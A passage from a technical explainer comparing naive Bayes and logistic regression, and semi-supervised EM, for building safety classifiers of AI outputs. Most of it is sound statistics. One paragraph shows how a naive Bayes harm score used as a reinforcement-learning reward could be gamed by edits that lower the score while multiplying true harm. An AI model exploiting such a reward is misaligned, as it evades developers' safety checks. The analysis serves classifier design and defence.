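- If the model is wrong, the discriminative fit has the lower approximation error and also the lower estimation error once m is large.

In both parts, "lower" includes ties. The discriminative fit has lower approximation error because of what it minimises. The claim about estimation error is more surprising, since low estimation error is supposed to be the main advantage of the generative method.

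The argument is a Taylor expansion. Let θ° be the value that a method converges to and θ̂ its estimate from m labels. Then

loss(θ̂) − loss(θ°) ≈ slope · (θ̂ − θ°) + ½ · curvature · (θ̂ − θ°)²,

where the slope and curvature are those of the log-loss at θ°. (With several parameters these become a vector and a matrix.) The estimate θ̂ is typically off by an amount of order 1/√m, so the slope term is of order 1/√m and the curvature term of order 1/m. The discriminative fit converges to the bottom of the log-loss valley, where the slope is zero, and only the faster term remains. A misspecified generative fit generally converges to a point partway up the side. There the slope isn't zero, and the estimation error is of order 1/√m.

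In Liang and Jordan's Theorem 2, the slope term has a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so to a first approximation a given set of labels is as likely to leave the generative fit better than its limit as worse. The 1/√m rate applies to how much the result varies with which outputs the developer happened to label, and the average penalty may be a good deal smaller.

When the model is correct, the slope is zero for both methods, so the curvature term determines the excess loss. For the discriminative fit, the average excess loss is then d/(2m), where d is the number of parameters. The generative fit does at least as well because it also learns from variation in the inputs. In Liang and Jordan's example, the input x and the label y each take two values, and all four combinations are equally likely. The model has one parameter for (x = 0, y = 1) and one for (x = 1, y = 1). As m grows,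 m times the average excess loss tends to 3/4 for the generative fit and 1 for the discriminative fit, so the generative fit needs about 375 labels to match the discriminative fit with 500.

The saving comes from the two-parameter model's assumption that the two values of x are equally common when y = 0. If x = 1 is more common than x = 0 overall, the joint fit attributes the surplus to cases with y = 1. With a third parameter for the distribution of x when y = 0, the joint fit could no longer do this, and it would estimate p(y | x) from the same simple proportions as the discriminative fit. Modelling the inputs therefore helps only if the model assumes some link between p(x) and p(y | x), and the harm under misspecification comes from a wrong assumption about that link.

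### The simulation and the tagging experiment

To check the rates, Liang and Jordan simulated a model with two inputs and two labels, like the cues and labels of two consecutive replies in a conversation. In the model they fitted, each label depends on its own reply's cue and on the other label. The true distribution could also contain a cross-link, which made the cue in one reply direct evidence about the other reply's label. Without the cross-link, the estimation error of both methods shrank at the rate 1/m. With a cross-link of strength 0.5, the discriminative fit's error still shrank at that rate, but the generative fit's rate slowed to 1/√m. With 20,000 examples, strengthening the cross-link raised the total error of both methods, but the generative fit's rose much more steeply.

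They then turned to part-of-speech tagging, in which a program marks each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. The generative method was essentially a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each tag depends only on the previous tag and that each word depends only on its own tag. The discriminative method used the same roughly two million features. They used articles from the *Wall Street Journal* as real text. They also sampled artificial sentences from the hidden Markov model they had just trained, so that this data would fit the model perfectly.

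| Test data | Training sentences | Accuracy, generative | Accuracy, discriminative | Log-loss, generative | Log-loss, discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text (model wrong) | 38,000 | 0.935 | 0.956 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sampled text (model right) | 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.879 | 7.3 | 12.4 |

The ranking reverses, as Corollary 1 predicts, but the two rows differ in the amount of training data as well as in whether the model is right. If the misspecification is mild enough, the generative fit might also win on real text with 1,000 sentences. Liang and Jordan don't report a run with 1,000 real sentences, which would have separated the two explanations. The real-text result is better evidence that a wrong model reduces accuracy, because with 38,000 sentences the generative fit had little estimation error. Its accuracy was 0.940 on the training sentences and 0.935 on the test sentences, so it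 hardly overfit. The discriminative fit's accuracy dropped more, from 0.977 to 0.956, but it still made about a third fewer mistakes on the test sentences.

Liang and Jordan expect joint models to keep the advantages of generative training even when their parameters can't be estimated separately, as they can in naive Bayes. For such models, their theorem establishes only a lower variance, like the 3/4 in the toy case, and not logarithmic growth.

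### How many labels until the methods tie

Corollary 1 says that with very many labels, any misspecification makes the generative fit worse than the discriminative one. Liang and Jordan call this a weakness of asymptotic analysis. They would still expect the generative fit to do better when the misspecification is very slight and the number of labels is moderate. A rough formula shows where that advantage would end.

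Suppose the discriminative fit has an excess loss of d/(2m). Suppose the generative fit has a permanent excess of b from its wrong model, plus an estimation error that is a fraction r of the discriminative one. The methods tie when

d/(2m) = b + r·d/(2m), which gives m = (1 − r)d / (2b).

With d = 1,000 parameters, r = 0.75 as in the toy case, and b = 0.05, the generative fit is ahead until 2,500 labels, when the discriminative fit overtakes it. Halving b or doubling d doubles the number of labels at which this happens. With b at about 0.23, as for the duplicated cue, it happens at roughly 550 labels.

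The formula makes several simplifications:

- It takes d/(2m) from theory for large m and applies it where m isn't large. At 500 labels and 1,000 parameters it gives the discriminative fit an excess loss of 1.0, although always answering 50% costs only 0.69. A developer would use a penalty on large weights here, and the formula ignores penalties.
- It assumes that the discriminative model is correct. If both are wrong, b should be the difference between their approximation errors, and the discriminative estimation error is no longer exactly d/(2m).
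- It holds r fixed. For naive Bayes, r should fall as features are added, because of the log n result. Misspecification can also change r, and the formula leaves out the fluctuations of order 1/√m.
- It measures log-loss, and a tie in log-loss needn't be a tie in error rate.

The formula is more believable with fewer parameters. With 64 features and a constant, d is 65, and at 500 labels the discriminative excess loss is 0.065. For r = 0.75, the generative fit has lower loss only if b is below about 0.016. Even with no estimation error (r = 0), it would need b below 0.065, and the duplicated cue alone adds more than three times that. On log-loss, naive Bayes with a few dozen overlapping features is therefore unlikely to beat logistic regression at 500 labels. The main reservation is that harmful outputs are rare. With five harmful examples among 500 labels, d/(2m) probably understates the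 excess loss of logistic regression, and naive Bayes could do better if the developer lacks a good penalty for logistic regression.

Nobody knows b or r beforehand. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* says it is impossible to predict which kind of model will do better on a particular dataset. The practical course is to train both and compare them on held-out labels, although 500 labels don't leave many to hold out.

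### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

The best-known defence of naive Bayes is Domingos and Pazzani's *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (1997). Zero-one loss is the plain error rate, which counts wrong verdicts and ignores bad probabilities that still lead to right ones. If the true probability of a class is 51% and naive Bayes estimates 99%, the estimate is terrible but the verdict is still the best available. Similarly, in the table of copies, the probabilities with two, three or four copies of the cue are far too high but stay below 50%, so naive Bayes correctly lets the output through.

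Their main example has three features, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A and the two classes are equally common. Let p be the probability of the positive class given A alone, and q the probability given C alone. The best rule chooses the positive class when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the positive class when q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). The two rules disagree on about 10% of the unit square of possible pairs (p, q). With five copies of A they disagree on about 18%, and the share never exceeds 25% however many copies there are. Counting A too often can change the decision only when A and C conflict and C is the stronger evidence.

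The equal classes matter in this example. When only 1 output in 100 is harmful, the low base rate is strong evidence that any given output is acceptable, but overcounted cues alone can outweigh it. Naive Bayes flagged 2,040 outputs for this reason.

Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes gives the best verdict in half of the space of possible true probabilities and estimates. A coin toss would also be right half the time, so data are needed to show how often naive Bayes gets the verdict right in practice. The theorem does show that the verdict can be right when the probabilities are wrong, since the probabilities are correct only in a vanishingly small part of the same space.

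Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a widely used decision-tree program, on 19 of 28 datasets from the UCI repository and less accurate on the other 9. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 77.2% for C4.5. Many of the datasets had strongly dependent features, but the average amount of dependence explained almost none of the difference between the methods (R² = 0.04). In simulations where C4.5 would eventually reach 100% accuracy and naive Bayes would never get below an error rate of about 30%, naive Bayes still did better with up to 1,000 examples. With more features, it kept its lead up to larger numbers of examples.

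Systematic error in a probability estimate raises zero-one loss less than random error does. An estimate that is always too high still gives the correct classification if it is on the correct side of 50%, but one that is right on average and varies a lot between training sets will sometimes fall on the wrong side. Naive Bayes tends to make systematic errors, while a flexible method trained on few labels makes more random ones.

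This study did not test logistic regression. C4.5 is far more flexible than a weighted sum and needs more data, so beating it is weak evidence about which method to choose within a generative-discriminative pair. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* cites a comparison across a range of applications in which naive Bayes did worse on average than logistic regression.

Their experiments suggest two ways to repair naive Bayes when features are correlated. The first is to merge two features into one, choosing the pair by trying every possible merger and keeping the one with the best cross-validated accuracy. On an artificial problem with six features, this raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.9% by merging the two least dependent features. Merging the two most dependent features instead lowered accuracy to 90.1%. The second, simpler repair is to add a constant to the score, chosen to maximise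 accuracy on the training labels. On a dataset of mushrooms, with 800 training examples, this raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%. In the example with five copies, a large enough constant would stop naive Bayes from flagging every output with the cue.

### Scores that someone thresholds or optimises

A filter that blocks any output more likely to be harmful than not can benefit fully from Domingos and Pazzani's argument. But few developers want that filter, because letting a harmful output through is usually worse than blocking an acceptable one. Domingos and Pazzani leave to future work the cases where one kind of error is worse than the other.

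In this example, three cues are independent within each class. Each appears in 60% of harmful cases and 20% of harmless ones, so its presence triples the odds of harm and its absence halves them. The feature list contains the first cue five times and each of the others once.

| Output | True probability of harm | Naive Bayes estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has only the first cue | 0.75% | 38% |
| Has only the other two cues | 4.3% | 0.28% |

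With a 50% cut-off, naive Bayes correctly passes both outputs, but it ranks them in the wrong order by a wide margin. If a missed harm is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is 1/31, or 3.2%, and the filter should block only the output with two cues, but naive Bayes blocks only the other one. Changing the cut-off can't fix this, because any cut-off that blocks the riskier output also blocks the safer one. *Temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds score by the same constant, makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the order.

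Developers do choose thresholds away from the middle. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares safety classifiers at the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items, and notes that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before a verdict, tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 99.8% of a reasoning classifier's scores were at 0 or 1. Limiting false alarms to 1% left that classifier with only about a tenth of its recall. These models are discriminative in the older sense, so extreme scores are not unique to naive Bayes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine safety classifiers built on language models also tended to be overconfident.

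Not every joint model shares the false confidence of naive Bayes, which comes from treating dependent features as independent. A richer joint model doesn't have to make that assumption. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) evaluates LLaDA-Guard, which scores a text under each class as a generative classifier does. Its calibration error (the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy) averaged 0.0875, the lowest of the classifiers compared.

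Wrong probabilities do the most harm when the score itself is the target. In *Naive Bayes for Regression*, Frank, Trigg and colleagues (1999) adapted naive Bayes to predict numbers instead of classes. On 32 datasets, nearly all real, it was almost uniformly worse than two more flexible regression methods, and they traced this to the independence assumption in further experiments. Their explanation, which fits with Domingos and Pazzani's, is that when the estimated distribution is somewhat wrong, the most likely class often stays the same but a predicted mean or median almost always changes.

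Reward models can have the same problem. Suppose a developer used the negative of the naive Bayes log-odds of harm as the reward in reinforcement learning. Removing the cue with five copies would raise the reward by 8.96, and removing an ordinary cue would raise it by 1.79, although both reduce the true odds of harm by the same factor of six. An edit that removed the duplicated cue and added four ordinary ones would still raise the reward by 1.79, even though it multiplied the true odds of harm by 6³ = 216. Such edits may be rare among the outputs the developer labelled, but training against the reward would make them more common, so a test on the original outputs could miss the problem.

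Correcting the order requires a separate weight for each piece of evidence. *Discriminative classification with generative features* computes the same log ratios as naive Bayes, then fits their weights with logistic regression. Naive Bayes sets every weight to one. For the cue with five copies, the fitted weights would add up to one, so the duplicated evidence would count once. In simulations with 32 features, this method always did better than ordinary logistic regression, and it overtook naive Bayes as the training set grew. Naive Bayes could still do better with the smallest training sets, because the weights have to be learned from the labels.

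## Adding unlabelled outputs to a joint model

The comparisons so far trained both methods only on the same labelled outputs. A joint model can also learn from the 500,000 unlabelled outputs. If the model is correct, it can learn mostly from these and need only a handful of labels. But Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that when the model is wrong, unlabelled data can raise a classifier's error even when more labelled data would lower it.

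### Why the pool affects only the joint fit

When an output has a label, the joint log-likelihood includes the term log p(x, y). When it has none, the fit adds up the probabilities for the two possible labels, and the term becomes

log p(x) = log[p(harmful) p(x | harmful) + p(acceptable) p(x | acceptable)].

Naive Bayes classifies using the class rates and feature shares in this formula, so fitting them to the pool changes the classifier.

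Logistic regression models only p(y | x). Whatever the weights are, the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1, so an unlabelled output adds log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood and has no effect on the fit. As Cozman and colleagues note, this applies only to fitting by maximum likelihood. A discriminative classifier can use unlabelled outputs in other ways, for example by training on its own confident predictions.

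### Expectation-maximisation for naive Bayes

With labels, fitting naive Bayes only takes counting. Without them, the likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum, and there is no direct formula for the best shares. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) gets around this by alternating between guessing the labels and counting. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell describe the procedure for text in a chapter of Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006):

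1. Fit naive Bayes to the labelled outputs alone.
2. Use it to compute the probability of harm for every unlabelled output (the E step).
3. Recompute the class rates and feature shares from all the outputs (the M step). An unlabelled output with a 73% probability of harm counts as 0.73 of a harmful output and 0.27 of an acceptable one. Labelled outputs keep their labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

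Suppose the three-feature classifier from the first table is trained further on 500,000 unlabelled outputs, and 480,000 of them have the features in exactly the proportions it predicts. The other 20,000 are harmless, but they all give instructions, name a dangerous substance and contain no refusal, perhaps because one customer writes safety sheets for a chemistry lab. The classifier gives each of these a 73% probability of harm, so the first E step counts them as about 14,700 harmful outputs and 5,300 acceptable ones. Across all the data, the harmful class now consists of 30 labelled outputs and about 43,500 guessed ones. The M step then raises the overall rate of harm from 6% to 8.7%, and the share of harmful outputs that name a dangerous substance from 60% to 73%. These changes raise the probability of harm for each of the 20,000 harmless outputs from 73% to 83%, although nobody has labelled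 anything new.

EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a local peak that isn't the highest. Nigam and colleagues also tried deterministic annealing, a variant that starts with a smoothed likelihood and gradually sharpens it. It found more probable models, but with few labels it often attached the wrong class names to the clusters. They point out that a person could usually fix this by reading the ten most typical words in each cluster.

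In tests on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to online discussion groups, using EM with 10,000 unlabelled posts made naive Bayes more accurate when labels were few. The benefit shrank as labels became plentiful. The task was to identify which group a post came from. This is close to identifying its topic, which is probably the most visible division in the text.

### A few labels to name the clusters

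Thomas Cover and Vittorio Castelli analysed the best case in two papers, published in 1995 and 1996. They assumed that the model can represent both classes exactly and that the mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that only one combination of class distributions and class rates could have produced the pool. Enough unlabelled outputs then determine both classes completely, except for which one is harmful, and a few labels are enough to tell which.

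Whether a mixture is identifiable depends on the features. Two yes/no features have four combinations, so the unlabelled pool gives three independent frequencies, too few to determine the five parameters of a two-class naive Bayes model. Three yes/no features give seven frequencies for seven parameters, and the solution is generally unique except that the names of the two classes can be swapped.

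In the 1996 paper, the developer knows the two class distributions but not their names or how common each class is. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, summarise the result as

E − E₀ = O(1/u) + exp(−Dm + o(m)),

where D = −log[2√(η(1 − η)) ∫√(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx].

Here E is the error rate, η is the share of one class, and p₁ and p₂ are the two class distributions. The integral is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. For the three features in the running example it is 0.60, and with 6% of outputs harmful, D is about 1.25. If we ignore the o(m) correction, each extra label divides the second term by about 3.5, and ten labels reduce it to a few millionths.

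The rarity of harm makes it easier to tell which cluster is which, although it was the main obstacle to estimating feature shares from labels. If most labelled outputs are acceptable and most fall in the larger cluster, that is strong evidence that the larger cluster is the acceptable one. If the classes were equal in size, D would be only about 0.5.

Estimating the clusters themselves takes a larger pool. Ratsaby and Venkatesh studied two equally common Gaussian classes with unknown centres. As Sinha and Belkin restate it, their bound on the excess error with n features, u unlabelled outputs and m labelled ones is of order n/u^(1/3) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with m. Even with 500,000 unlabelled outputs, n/u^(1/3) is 0.81 for 64 features, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the constant multiplying that term is small.

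Sinha and Belkin then let the true class distributions differ from the model's by a small amount ε. The excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels only until it is of order ε. Reducing it further requires a more flexible method, and the excess error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Enlarging the unlabelled pool beyond a certain size doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of an imperfect model. This is still a fairly favourable case, since each class stays close to one component of the model.

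### Where the fit converges when the model is wrong

In many cases the clusters in the pool don't match the classes. Suppose each output has a probability λ of getting a label, regardless of its content. Theorem 1 of Cozman and colleagues states that, as the number of outputs grows, the maximum-likelihood fit converges to the parameters that maximise

λ E[log p(x, y)] + (1 − λ) E[log p(x)],

where E[·] is the average over the true distribution. The proof treats "unlabelled" as a third value of the label. A share λ of the outputs then contributes log p(x, y) to the likelihood and the rest contribute log p(x), and the general theorem on maximum likelihood for misspecified models does the rest.

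Since log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x), the same objective is

E[log p(x)] + λ E[log p(y | x)].

The fit gives full weight to describing the outputs and a weight of only λ, about 0.001 in the running case, to predicting their labels. If the model is correct, the same parameters maximise both terms, so λ doesn't affect the limit. If the model is wrong, lowering λ moves the fit continuously from the classifier that labels alone would give towards one based purely on clustering.

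The labels have very little influence at this ratio. A classifier that always predicts the base rate of 6% has a log-loss of 0.227 per label, or about 113 over 500 labels. A perfect classifier has a log-loss of zero, so even perfect label predictions would raise the log-likelihood by only about 113. The model can gain as much by raising the log-likelihood of the 500,500 outputs by an average of 0.00023 each.

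### Outputs that split by topic

To see what pure clustering can do, suppose half of the outputs are about chemistry, and 6% of outputs are harmful whatever their topic. Five features mark the topic, each appearing in 90% of chemistry outputs and 10% of the others. The three features from the earlier table mark harm. Naive Bayes has only two classes, which can represent either the topic or harm. The table compares the log-likelihood of each option with that of a model that treats all the features as unrelated and always predicts 6%.

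| What the two classes represent | Gain from describing the outputs | Gain from predicting the 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6,000 | 48 |
| Topic | 589,000 | −2,100 |

The model scores about 581,000 higher when its classes represent topic instead of harm. The labels reduce the score for topic by only 2,100. A classifier fitted this way flags nearly everything on one topic and is wrong about half the time. EM starts from the labels, so it might stop at a lower peak where the classes still represent harm, but nothing guarantees this.

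One remedy is to let each class contain several clusters. In this example, two clusters per class would cover every combination of topic and harm. Nigam and colleagues found that a richer model of this kind restored the benefit of unlabelled data in text domains where plain naive Bayes had failed. But real outputs also differ in language, length, format and tone. If each of these four differences splits every cluster in two, the original four clusters become 64, and 30 harmful labels are too few to identify reliably which are harmful. Another remedy is to give the unlabelled outputs less weight in the likelihood.

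### Two examples with a slightly wrong model

The pool can also do harm without changing what the classes represent. Cozman and Cohen's chapter in Chapelle and colleagues gives a fictitious example of predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. The sex affects the craving, and only the craving affects the weight gain, so naive Bayes is wrong to assume that the two features are independent given the sex.

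With labels alone, naive Bayes correctly estimates that 60% of mothers carrying girls and 25% of those carrying boys gain less than 15 pounds. Its decisions are optimal, with an error rate of 15%. As the unlabelled data come to dominate, these estimates move to 78% and 7%, and the error rate rises to 22%. Naive Bayes assumes that features are correlated only through the class, so the fit exaggerates the link between sex and weight gain to account for a correlation that comes from the craving. Something similar could happen with harm. Instructions and dangerous substances occur together in recipes for both cleaning products and poisons, so a joint fit to the pool would probably overstate how strongly each is linked to harm.

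Their second example has two continuous features, x₁ and x₂. Class A makes up 60% of the data and has its centre at (0, 1.5). Class B makes up the other 40% and has its centre at (1.5, 0). All the variances are 1. The features are independent within class A but have a correlation of 0.8 within class B. The developer knows the centres and variances, wrongly assumes independence in both classes, and has to estimate only η, the share of class A. The classifier assigns a point to class A if it lies above the line

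x₂ = x₁ + (2/3) log((1 − η)/η).

With labels, the estimated share is the correct 0.6, the line is x₂ = x₁ − 0.270, and the error rate is 7.36%. In the unlabelled limit, the estimated share is 0.545, the line is x₂ = x₁ − 0.120, and the error rate is 8.14%. The best line with this slope is x₂ = x₁ − 0.458, with an error rate of 6.98%.

The shift has a geometric explanation. The correlation squeezes class B into a narrow band parallel to the line, so fewer of its points stray onto A's side than the model predicts. The fit accounts for the missing points by lowering A's share, which moves the line further from the best one. A negative correlation spreads class B out across the line and has the opposite effect:

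| Correlation within class B | Best offset | Offset from labels | Offset from the pool | Effect of the pool on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.458 | −0.270 | −0.120 | Raises it |
| −0.8 | −0.372 | −0.270 | −0.345 | Lowers it |
| −0.2 | −0.290 | −0.270 | −0.294 | Lowers it, most of all at λ ≈ 0.08 |

Labels alone don't give the best line in any of these cases, so the line could shift in either direction, and the shift may help. The developer can't tell which way it will shift without knowing the correlation, and would use a better model if they knew it.

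### Few labels, many features

The theorem describes the limit a classifier approaches as the amount of data grows. With very few labels, a classifier may be so far from its own limit that moving towards a worse one still improves it. Cozman and colleagues showed this on Adult, a public dataset of census records used to predict income. They trained naive Bayes on 30, 300 or 3,000 labelled records, with up to about 10,000 unlabelled ones added. The unlabelled records lowered the error for the smallest labelled set and raised it for the larger ones.

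The effect of unlabelled data also depends on the number of features. In simulations by Cozman and Cohen, each feature depended on the class and on at most one other feature, which violates the assumptions of naive Bayes. With 10 features, adding unlabelled data raised the error. With 49 features, it lowered the error when labels were scarce and raised it when they were plentiful. More features mean more parameters to estimate, so a model trained only on labelled data is noisier and unlabelled data can improve it more. Cozman and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason unlabelled data have helped with text, where a vocabulary has thousands of words.

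A developer with 500 labels falls between the 300 and 3,000 labels used in the Adult experiment. If they use a few dozen hand-written features, their problem is also similar in size, so adding the pool of unlabelled outputs is more likely to hurt naive Bayes than help it.

 With thousands of word features, the balance could tip the other way.

Another public dataset, Shuttle, is closer to the running case in its ratio of labelled to unlabelled records. In a draft of their paper, Cozman and colleagues report that adding 43,400 unlabelled records to 100 labelled ones made naive Bayes perform worse. Its error rose steadily as they shifted weight from the labelled records to the unlabelled ones. Models that allowed for dependent features did much better with the same kind of data.

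They advise training a classifier on the labels first, as a baseline. If adding the unlabelled outputs makes the results worse, that is evidence that the model is wrong, and the developer can revise it. With only 30 harmful outputs among the labels, though, this comparison will be noisy. They also suggest that a few hundred well-chosen extra labels may help more than thousands of unlabelled examples.

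### The cluster assumption

The usual condition for the distribution of outputs to contain information about the label is the *cluster assumption*. Chapelle and colleagues state it as the assumption that points in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class. Equivalently, the boundary between the classes should run through a region with few points. This is plausible for handwritten digits, because few people write anything halfway between a 0 and a 1.

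This is more doubtful for harmful outputs, partly because they are rare. Suppose each output has a single score, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around a mean of 0 for acceptable outputs and 3 for harmful ones. If the classes are equally common, the density of the pool dips at 1.5, which is also the best boundary. If 6% of outputs are harmful, the best boundary is at 2.4, and the density falls steadily through that point. A correct Gaussian mixture could still recover both classes from the shape of the density, but a method that searches for gaps would find none.

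### Does the label cause the text, or the text the label?

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that whether unlabelled inputs help depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They assume that the process that produces a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect contain no information about each other. If the input x causes the label y, then p(x) contains no information about p(y | x), so unlabelled inputs don't help to learn it. If the label causes the input, then p(y) and p(x | y) are independent in this sense. Both p(x) and p(y | x) depend on these two distributions, so learning about p(x) can help with p(y | x). Handwritten digits are an example of this second case, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image.

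A rater's verdict on an AI output is an effect of the text. Two companies could apply different guidelines to the same 500,000 outputs, and no one could tell from the outputs which guidelines were used. The causal argument therefore predicts that adding unlabelled outputs will help little. It predicts a larger gain if the label records an intention that shaped the text, as when a developer instructs a model to write harmful replies and uses the instruction as the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) makes the same distinction for classifying a writer's intent. The label is a cause if the writer states the intent before writing, and an effect if someone else infers it afterwards. But a classifier trained on instructions learns to detect the instruction, and the model may have followed that instruction badly or written something that raters find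 harmless.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against published results. Self-training (retraining a classifier on its own predictions) significantly reduced the error on several of 26 datasets from the UCI repository, but on none of the three where the inputs cause the label. When the target was a number, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets where the target causes the inputs (p = 0.016), but gave no significant gain on the nine where the inputs cause the target (p = 0.65). They sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and the groups are small.

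Jin and colleagues did the same for language tasks, with a larger sample:

| Direction | Results | Mean gain from unlabelled data | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | 55 | 0.04 points | 4.23 |
| Label causes text | 50 | 1.70 points | 2.05 |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but gains vary widely among tasks where the text causes the label. The 95% confidence interval for their mean gain runs from about −1.1 to 1.2 points, and some of these tasks must have gained or lost several points. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of published studies may have affected the comparison. The results also cover many methods, including discriminative ones, so they don't test joint models in particular.

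They also ran a controlled experiment with English text and a copy enciphered by shifting each letter 13 places. They added noise to one of the two texts, which made it the effect and the other the cause. Unlabelled data improved the prediction of the effect by 1.8 or 4.1 points of BLEU (a measure of overlap with the correct text), depending on which text was the effect, and the prediction of the cause by 38 points in both cases. However, the models that predicted the cause had more room to improve, because they started at about 8 points, while those that predicted the effect started at 17 to 19.

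Safety labels may not fit neatly into either causal direction. Harmful intent in a prompt can shape the output, which then shapes the verdict. If verdicts mostly match the intent, clusters of outputs that reflect intent will also help predict the verdict. The assumption that outputs are independent of how raters judge them may also fail, because developers revise their guidelines after reading outputs and train language models on earlier human ratings. For example, refusals are common and similar to one another because developers trained the model to produce them. These links could make the unlabelled pool more useful than the causal argument predicts, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

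### What a finite pool can add

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, asked how much the pool can help when the cluster assumption holds. They studied the prediction of a number that varies smoothly within each cluster but may jump between clusters. If the gap between clusters is wide compared with the typical distance between labelled points, the labelled points are enough to find the clusters and the pool adds nothing. If the gap is narrower than the distance between unlabelled points, the clusters can't be found even with the pool. Unlabelled data help when the gap is between these two distances. They also help when clusters overlap, if the overlap is wide enough to detect from the pool.

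In d dimensions, the typical spacing between m points is of order m^(−1/d). The table gives this spacing as a fraction of the width of the space, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Distance between 500 labelled outputs | Distance between 500,000 unlabelled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

With a thousand times as much data, the pool can reveal gaps about 30 times narrower than the labels can in two dimensions, but only about 10% narrower in 64. The full guarantee also requires u to be much larger than m^(2d), which is about 60 billion for 500 labels and two dimensions. The pool can help more if the outputs effectively vary along only a few dimensions, because a learning method can then essentially work in that smaller space, as Chapelle and colleagues point out.

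Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) were more pessimistic. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, they argue that without very strong assumptions about the labels, unlabelled data can't improve the guarantee on how many labels a learner needs. For simple classifiers on a line and a smooth distribution of inputs, they proved that even complete knowledge of that distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjecture that something similar holds in general. They also show that common methods can go wrong even when each class forms a single-peaked cluster.

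These are worst-case results, and unlabelled outputs may help more on a particular dataset. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* gives a theoretical result in the opposite direction, and Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, write that the conditions for an improvement are not fully understood. If the developer could gain at most a factor of two, the 500,000 unlabelled outputs would be worth about as much as 500 more labels, which cost between $500 and $5,000.

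## Objectives that mix joint and conditional likelihood

Unlabelled outputs make a joint model's estimates less noisy, but they can also pull a wrong model away from the labels. Most methods that try to keep the benefit and limit the damage come down to choosing one number. With enough data, they maximise

E[log p(y | x)] + c E[log p(x)],

where c is the weight on describing the outputs, relative to predicting their labels. Discriminative training sets c = 0, and a joint fit to the labelled outputs alone sets c = 1. Adding the pool in the ordinary way raises c to 1/λ, which is 1,001 with 500 labels and 500,000 unlabelled outputs.

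### Giving the pool less weight

*Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents Using EM* (Nigam, McCallum and colleagues, 2000) multiplies the log-likelihood of each unlabelled document by a weight w between 0 and 1. This changes only the M step of EM, where an unlabelled output with a 73% probability of harm adds 0.73w to the count of harmful outputs instead of 0.73. In the running case, c becomes 1 + 1,000w.

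They tested this on WebKB, a collection of university web pages in four categories, with 2,500 pages left unlabelled. With four labelled pages, adding the unlabelled pool at full weight raised the accuracy of naive Bayes from 40% to 55%. With 240, it lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%. They then chose w, the weight of each unlabelled page, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each labelled page after removing that page from the training data. With 240 labelled pages, this cut the pool's share of the total weight from 91% to 5%, so each unlabelled page counted for about 1/200 of a labelled one. Accuracy was then 82%, not significantly better than the 81% from labelled pages alone, so the weighting mostly prevented harm at this number of labels.

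On 20 Newsgroups, the pool helped even at full weight, raising accuracy from 52% to 66% with 300 labels and from 76% to 78% with 5,500. Naive Bayes needed 2,000 labels to reach 70% without the pool and 600 with it. With 20 classes, though, 300 labels is only 15 per class and 5,500 is 275. The developer's 30 harmful outputs are closer to 15, and the 470 acceptable ones are well above 275.

### More clusters than classes

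A low weight discards most of the information in the unlabelled pool. The alternative is to improve the model, for example by letting each class contain several clusters. Nigam and colleagues give the example of a sports class in which "ice" appears with "puck" and "bat" with "base". Separate clusters for hockey and baseball can represent these pairings, which a single set of word frequencies can't. EM then has to estimate the cluster of every document, including the labelled ones, because a label only narrows down the options.

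Their test on Reuters news articles resembles safety classification because the task is to find one topic among many. Each classifier had 10 articles on the topic, 40 on other topics and 7,000 unlabelled ones. The table shows the precision-recall breakeven point, averaged over ten topics. This is the value at which the share of flagged articles that are on topic equals the share of on-topic articles that are flagged.

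| Clusters for "other topics" | Labels only | Labels and pool |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Best number, judged on the test set | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| Number chosen by cross-validation | – | 59.1 |

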